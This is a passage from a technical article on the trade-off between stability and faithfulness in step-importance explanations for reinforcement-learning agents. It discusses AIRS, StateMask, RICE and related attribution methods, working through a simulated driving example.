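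A harder collision would change the later states, so the scores could differ greatly from then on. The score of step 2 could still change only slightly, because the encoder works forwards and the hidden vector for step 2 contains no information about the collision at step 3. If the two cars' vectors are 0.05 apart at step 2, *L* = 2 lets the score for that step rise from 0.15 to at most 0.25, far below the correct 0.70. The constraint is therefore tightest before the collision, when the agent could still have avoided it.

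### Jumps in the explanation and jumps in the task

When the highest-scoring step differs between two similar drives, the scores alone don't show whether the explanation model or the task caused the difference. An analyst can find out by replaying both drives in the simulator and randomising one step at a time.

| Effect of randomising each step | Scores are similar | Scores differ |
|---|---|---|
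| Similar in both drives | The explanation is stable and may be right | The explanation model caused the jump |
| Different in the two drives | The explanation misses a turning point | The jump may belong to the task |

The agent's behavior can also justify a jump in importance scores between similar episodes. If the agent steers the car past the barrier on the left from one starting position and on the right from the next, different steps may matter in the two episodes, even though the car arrives safely in both.

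At the speed Yu and colleagues reported, this takes about 17 minutes per drive, which is too slow to do for every explanation but practical for a sample of suspicious pairs. The analyst should repeat each replay several times because random actions make the measured effects vary.

The Jacobian-matching penalty uses only the explanation model's slopes, so it discourages steep changes in the scores whether or not the simulator would confirm them.

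### What the impossibility results prove

The best-known theorem on this conflict concerns people who want to change a model's decision, such as an applicant who wants to know how to raise a poor credit score. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, consider explanations that give each input feature a positive or negative weight. Together, the weights give a direction in which the user could change the input. The explanation provides recourse if a change in that direction, within the user's reach, achieves what the user wants. If no reachable change would help, any explanation is acceptable.

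The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The user's satisfaction depends only on the model's output before and after the change.
- There is some output that leaves the user dissatisfied, and another that would satisfy the user.
- The possible inputs include a straight line longer than the user's reach, and the user may move freely along it.

Under these assumptions, there is always a continuous model for which no continuous explanation method can provide recourse. The theorem also covers methods with a finite Lipschitz constant, because they are continuous.

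Even for a simple model, a continuous explanation can fail to show the user which way to move. Let *f*(*x*) = *x*², and suppose the user wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move *x* by at most 2. Only moving left works when *x* is below −0.75, only moving right works when it is above 0.75, and either direction works in between. An explanation must therefore be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75, so a continuous one must be zero somewhere in between. At that point it gives no direction, although both would work. SmoothGrad's explanation for this model is 2*x*, which is zero at *x* = 0.

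A car heading for the middle of a barrier has the same problem. It can avoid the barrier by steering left or right, but advice that changes continuously from "left" to "right" must at some point be "straight on", which would send the car into the barrier.

Fokkema and colleagues also tested a program that checks the contrast in profile pictures. For one rejected picture, LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all produced a flat map of importance scores, although darkening the background could have changed the decision.

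The theorem doesn't imply that every model has this conflict. If the acceptable inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set, the direction to the nearest acceptable input changes continuously. A barrier at the edge of the road can leave one unbroken range of safe positions, which is convex, while a barrier in the middle splits the safe positions into two separate ranges, which together are not convex.

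Fokkema and colleagues point out that inputs with more than one nearest solution are a problem even when they are very rare, because everyone near such an input has a neighbour with a very different explanation. They conclude that recourse should take priority over robustness when the two conflict.

#### What carries over to step scores

The continuity requirement still holds, since the Lipschitz constraint is even stricter. The limit on how much the user can change also has a counterpart, because an analyst usually wants to change only a few actions. But AIRS gives each step a single unsigned importance score, so an analyst can't use the scores to decide whether to steer left or right.

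This lets them avoid the theorem's contradiction. The scores of steps 2 and 3 can change gradually from (0.70, 0.10) through (0.40, 0.40) to (0.10, 0.70) without both falling to zero. If the two scores are equal exactly at the boundary between the drives, the correct step ranks first on both sides.

If two steps' scores are tied at the boundary, continuity limits the lead one can have over the other to √2 · *L* · *d* at a distance *d* from it. With *L* = 2, the lead is at most 0.03 for a car one centimetre from the boundary, and a lead of 0.50 requires a distance of at least 18 centimetres. A small *L* therefore makes a correct ranking of steps hard to distinguish from noise, although continuity doesn't force the ranking to be wrong.

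Sengupta and colleagues argue that where a model's output jumps, a locally faithful explanation can't be stable, because it has to jump too and therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant. The argument requires faithfulness, since constant scores would be stable even at a jump.

The networks in AIRS normally have a continuous output, so the result doesn't apply to the explanation model. It is relevant to the simulator, where the reward can drop by 21 points between two almost identical starting positions. Even there, it doesn't limit the scores directly, because *g* can account for the drop while *θ* stays the same.

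This would change if AIRS reported the products *θ* · *g*, a repair discussed earlier. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) shows that SHAP values can be stable only if the model is, because they add up to the model's output. The products in AIRS add up to the predicted reward, apart from the constant *b*, so if the predictions for two drives differ by 21, the products must differ by at least 21 in total, however similar the drives are.

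*The Attribution Impossibility* concerns seed stability. If one model relies more on the first of two related features, and an equally good model relies more on the second, no single ranking can agree with both. The paper proves that this can happen whenever the two features share any information. Neighbouring steps of a drive share a lot of information, since the car's position barely changes between them. A developer who wants the same ranking from every retrained model may therefore have to accept ties, or score a group of steps together, as AIRS does with its 50-step windows.

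### When averaging costs nothing

Stability doesn't always reduce fidelity. Yeh and colleagues showed in 2019 that averaging an explanation over nearby inputs can, under certain conditions, make it less sensitive without making it less faithful. They measured faithfulness by how well an explanation predicts the effect of changing the input.

An example is *f*(*x*) = *x* + 0.001 · sin(10,000*x*), a straight line with a tiny ripple. Its slope swings between −9 and 11, and inputs only 0.0003 apart can fall at opposite extremes. If the input rises by 0.05, the output rises by about 0.05, but a slope of 11 predicts a rise of 0.55. Averaging the slope over input noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 gives almost exactly 1, which predicts a rise of 0.05, so the averaged explanation is more stable and more accurate.

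When behaviour really changes, the result depends on which question the explanation is used to answer. The function *x* + 9 · max(0, *x* − 1) from earlier has a slope of 1 at *x* = 0.95, but averaging the slope over noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives 3.78.

| Rise in the input | True rise in the output | Predicted from the slope at 0.95 | Predicted from the averaged slope |
|---|---|---|---|
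| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.38 |

Averaging makes the prediction worse for the small change but better for the large one. A developer could average the correct scores over slightly different drives near the barrier. At the boundary, half of those drives would clear the barrier and half would clip it, so the scores for steps 2 and 3 would average 0.43 and 0.38. These averages describe the mixture reasonably well but fit neither kind of drive.

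Averaging therefore helps most when the variation comes from the explanation model and has no counterpart in the simulator.

A good local fit is not evidence that scores are stable. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) grouped numerical inputs into bins and examined how the explanations changed. LIME's median local fit stayed between 0.543 and 0.545, where 1 is perfect. Yet with three bins, the importance score for age changed by more than LIME's random variation could explain.

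### Stable scores can be wrong about the agent

An explanation model only has to predict the final reward, so it can use the consequences of a mistake instead of the mistake itself. Suppose a car stops after a serious collision. Its speed afterwards predicts a low reward very well, so the model may give the steps after the collision the highest scores. Every retrained model could do the same, and similar crashes would get similar scores. But randomising the agent's actions after the collision might not change the reward, whereas a different action just before it could have avoided a 21-point loss.

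A stability penalty can't correct this, because it contains no information about what would happen if the agent acted differently. Recent evidence from image classification is mixed on whether training a model on its explanations works better.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, put pictures of clothes on unrelated backgrounds and added misleading clues. In one version, a coloured square in the corner usually matched the type of clothing. They then tried different ways to make classifiers use the clothes instead of the clues. Some methods penalised explanations that highlighted anything outside the clothes. Others changed the training images, for instance by removing everything except the clothes.

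| Training method | Largest average gain in accuracy | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Constrain the explanation | 1.6 percentage points | Explanations highlight the clothes more |
| Change the training images | 4.8 percentage points | The classifier relies on the clothes more, if the clue is easy to remove |

The penalties increased the share of importance assigned to the clothes by up to 14 percentage points on average. Neither approach reliably made the explanations more faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues tested this by altering the parts of an image ranked most important and checking how the output changed.

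The most striking case combined the training methods on images with a strong corner clue. The classifier became more accurate when the clue was misleading and relied more on the clothes, and its explanations highlighted the clothes more. But the explanations became less faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training had shifted the explanations towards the clothes more than it had shifted the classifier's behaviour.

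These penalties control where an explanation points, not how fast it changes, and the experiment involved no reinforcement learning. The experiment is still a reason to be cautious about AIRS, which also includes a property of the explanation in its training loss. Training may improve that property without improving what the explanation is supposed to describe.

### Randomising actions instead of predicting rewards

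*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) avoids reward prediction. It attributes EDGE's low fidelity to its model's limited capacity and errors in its reward predictions, and argues that EDGE handles long episodes poorly. AIRS uses a more flexible model, but the criticism partly applies to it, because its scores also come from an approximation of the reward.

StateMask instead trains a second agent, the mask. At each step, the mask takes the current state as input and either lets the original agent act or replaces its action with a random one. It is trained to randomise as many actions as it can while keeping the expected total reward the same. A step is important if the mask is likely to keep the original agent's action.

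In Pong, for example, the agent can move randomly while the ball travels towards the opponent, but not when the ball is about to reach the agent's paddle. The highlighted steps matched this pattern.

Cheng and colleagues tested StateMask on ten games. With the mask in place, the agents' rewards differed from the original rewards by 5.17% on average and 14.98% at most. StateMask had the highest fidelity in every game, and its lead over EDGE was particularly large in StarCraft II and the card game DouDizhu.

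They also attacked agents at the 10% of steps that each method rated most important. The table shows how far the agents' win rates fell, in percentage points.

| Game | StateMask | EDGE |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 84.9 | 63.0 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 35.9 | 2.6 |
| Connect 4 | 35.4 | 33.3 |
| DouDizhu | 29.9 | 0.3 |
| StarCraft II | 83.0 | 70.0 |

The EDGE result in You-Shall-Not-Pass needs some caution, because Guo and colleagues had reported a fall of 35 points when they attacked 30 steps of that game. The difference between the methods may therefore depend heavily on the agent or the set-up. The comparison also doesn't include AIRS.

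StateMask changes the agent's actions during training, so it can learn to treat the steps after a collision as unimportant. If nothing the car does in those steps affects the reward, the mask can randomise all of them. This method requires a simulator, whereas AIRS can learn from recordings.

The mask can also miss important steps when their effects cancel out. If randomising one step gains 10 points and randomising another loses 10, randomising both leaves the expected reward unchanged, so the mask may do so. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

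#### What the mask does for stability

StateMask scores each step from its current state alone, so small differences can't build up in an encoder over 1,000 steps. But its training objective has no stability term, and a small change in state can still change the mask network's output sharply. StateMask also uses the expected reward, which averages over what might happen next, so two cars in nearly the same state may get similar scores even if one later clips the barrier. Yu and colleagues raised the same objection to value functions.

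Importance scores may also vary between random seeds. Suppose a car can avoid the barrier by acting correctly at either step 2 or step 3. One mask could randomise step 2 and protect step 3, while another does the opposite, and both would preserve the reward. The researchers repeated their fidelity tests with three seeds, but masks can have consistent fidelity scores without protecting the same steps.

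*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the follow-up method, simplifies the training. It assumes that random actions are no better on average than the agent's own, so randomising the agent's actions can't raise the expected reward. The mask is then trained only to maximise the agent's reward plus a small bonus for each action it randomises. Training took 16.8% less time on average, and fidelity was similar.

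The bonus can create a new kind of jump in importance scores. Suppose it is 0.01, and randomising a step loses the agent 0.009 points in one state and 0.011 in a nearby one. If the rest of the episode stays the same, the best mask always randomises the step in the first state and never in the second, so the importance score jumps from 0 to 1 although the true losses differ by only 0.002 points. A trained network may smooth out the jump, but the objective doesn't require it to, and the reported comparisons of fidelity and training time don't measure whether it does.

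RICE continues training an agent partly from its usual starting states and partly from steps that the mask rates as critical. Cheng and colleagues compared this with using randomly chosen steps in place of the critical ones, a control that was missing from Yu and colleagues' retraining experiment.

| Task | Before | Random steps | Steps chosen by the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockchain mining | 14.36 | 15.09 | 16.56 |
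| Network defence | −23.64 | −25.94 | −20.02 |
| Driving | 10.30 | 11.72 | 17.03 |
| Malware mutation | 42.20 | 48.60 | 57.53 |

In driving, the mask's steps improved the score by 6.73, compared with 1.42 for random steps. This is good evidence that an explanation can be useful without a stability penalty. The benefit also depends on how the developer uses the explanation. When the researchers restarted the driving agent only from critical steps, its score fell to 7.62, which they attribute to overfitting.

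### Choosing *L* and *λ*

A developer who still wants a stability constraint can base *L* on replays. They can collect pairs of similar drives with the same outcome and randomise actions to measure how much the true importance of the steps differs. If nearly all pairs that are 0.05 apart differ by less than 0.08, an *L* of 0.08/0.05 = 1.6 is enough for them. Pairs with different outcomes need a separate measurement, because the near-barrier pair required an *L* of 15.6.

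*L* is only meaningful if the hidden vectors have a fixed scale. After training, the developer should also check whether the network stays within the limit. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) notes that certified limits are available for small networks. This makes the importance network a good candidate for certification, though the recurrent encoder is harder to certify.

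The penalty weight *λ* has no such direct meaning, so the developer has to try several values. Chen and colleagues describe the same trade-off for Lipschitz penalties in general, where too much smoothing makes a network worse at its main task. Their robot controllers used *λ* = 0.001 in two simulated tasks, but that value doesn't transfer to AIRS because AIRS has a different loss and penalty.

A reasonable rule is to choose the smallest *λ* that makes same-outcome pairs stable enough, then check that fidelity hasn't fallen. The developer should check drives near an outcome boundary separately, because there may be too few of them to change the overall average much. For example, if these drives make up 5% of the test set and their relative reward difference falls from 2 to 1, their explanations are no better than chance. With the other drives unchanged at 2, the overall average falls only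 to 1.95.

The developer should also choose a measure of fidelity before comparing values of *λ*, because different measures can favour different explanations. For AIRS, the most relevant test is to change the agent's actions.

#### Relaxing the constraint near a boundary

One way to allow justified jumps is to add a term for the difference in final reward:

‖*θ*(*X*) − *θ*(*Y*)‖ ≤ *L* · ‖*X* − *Y*‖ + *M* · |*R*(*X*) − *R*(*Y*)|

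Here *R* is the recorded reward, and *M* sets how much more the scores may differ for each point of difference in reward. With *L* = 2 and *M* = 0.035, the scores of the near-barrier pair may differ by up to 0.1 + 0.035 × 21 = 0.84, which is enough for the correct scores. The scores of two equally successful drives at the same distance may still differ by at most 0.1.

This formula is an untested suggestion with three weaknesses. It permits a jump without checking that the new scores are correct. It doesn't help when the agent switches from passing on the left to passing on the right and earns the same reward either way. It also requires pairs of similar drives, which the developer would have to create in the simulator.

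With the Jacobian-matching penalty, which uses no pairs, the developer could instead lower *λ* for any drive whose outcome changes when the car starts a few centimetres to one side. Chen and colleagues penalise steepness only at the states their robots visit, but that alone wouldn't be enough here because some recorded drives lie close to the boundary.

### Reporting where an explanation holds

A developer can report how stable the scores are instead of forcing them to stay the same. The explanation-cards paper defines a format for doing this with SHAP values. Each explanation includes the scores, a region around the input, and a tolerance for each score. It is valid if no score changes by more than its tolerance anywhere in the region. A user can then tell whether the explanation also applies to a car that started five centimetres further right.

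STACHE, the method by Elashkin and Grumberg described earlier, does something similar for an agent's individual actions. It reports the region in which the action stays the same and the smallest changes that would make the agent choose another. Because it runs the actual agent at every state, it has no approximation error.

We can learn little from the size of the region unless we know what the action is for. In the taxi game, a half-trained agent chose to drive away from its passenger in one state, and any change to that state altered its choice. The fully trained agent chose the right direction there, and that choice held across 125 states. But when the right action was to pick up the passenger, an untrained agent's wrong choice held across nine states, while the trained agent's choice held across only three.

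Small changes to a state can also reveal a fault in an agent. In a small grid world, one agent's decision to move forward held in only two states. Moving the agent by one cell made it turn right instead, which Elashkin and Grumberg interpret as a sign of a brittle strategy.

STACHE works only with discrete states, and its exact search becomes slow when the region is large. It also explains only single actions, although Elashkin and Grumberg plan to extend it to whole trajectories.

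A simplified version could already work for the driving agent. The developer would move the starting position one centimetre at a time, rerun the drive, and record the outcome and the highest-scoring step. The report might look like this:

| Starting position | Outcome | Most important step |
|---|---|---|
| 12 cm left to 4 cm right of the original | Clears the barrier | 3. Steers round it |
| 5 to 9 cm right | Clips the barrier | 2. Nears the barrier |

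Near the boundary, the report could list both steps. Fokkema and colleagues suggest such sets as a way around their theorem, because a set of options can change more gradually than a single option.

A change of step between 4 and 5 centimetres would be understandable, since the outcome changes too. A change between 2 and 3 centimetres, where both cars clear the barrier, would be a reason to replay the drives and find out whether the explanation model is at fault. Unlike STACHE's exact search, this check would give no certainty about positions between those tested.

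The report should also state how the developer produced the scores. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every method for scoring features relies on assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. For AIRS, the relevant choices include the distance between drives, the steps that the filter removed, *λ*, and the length of the highlighted window. Changing the window length could move the highlight even if every step score stayed the same.
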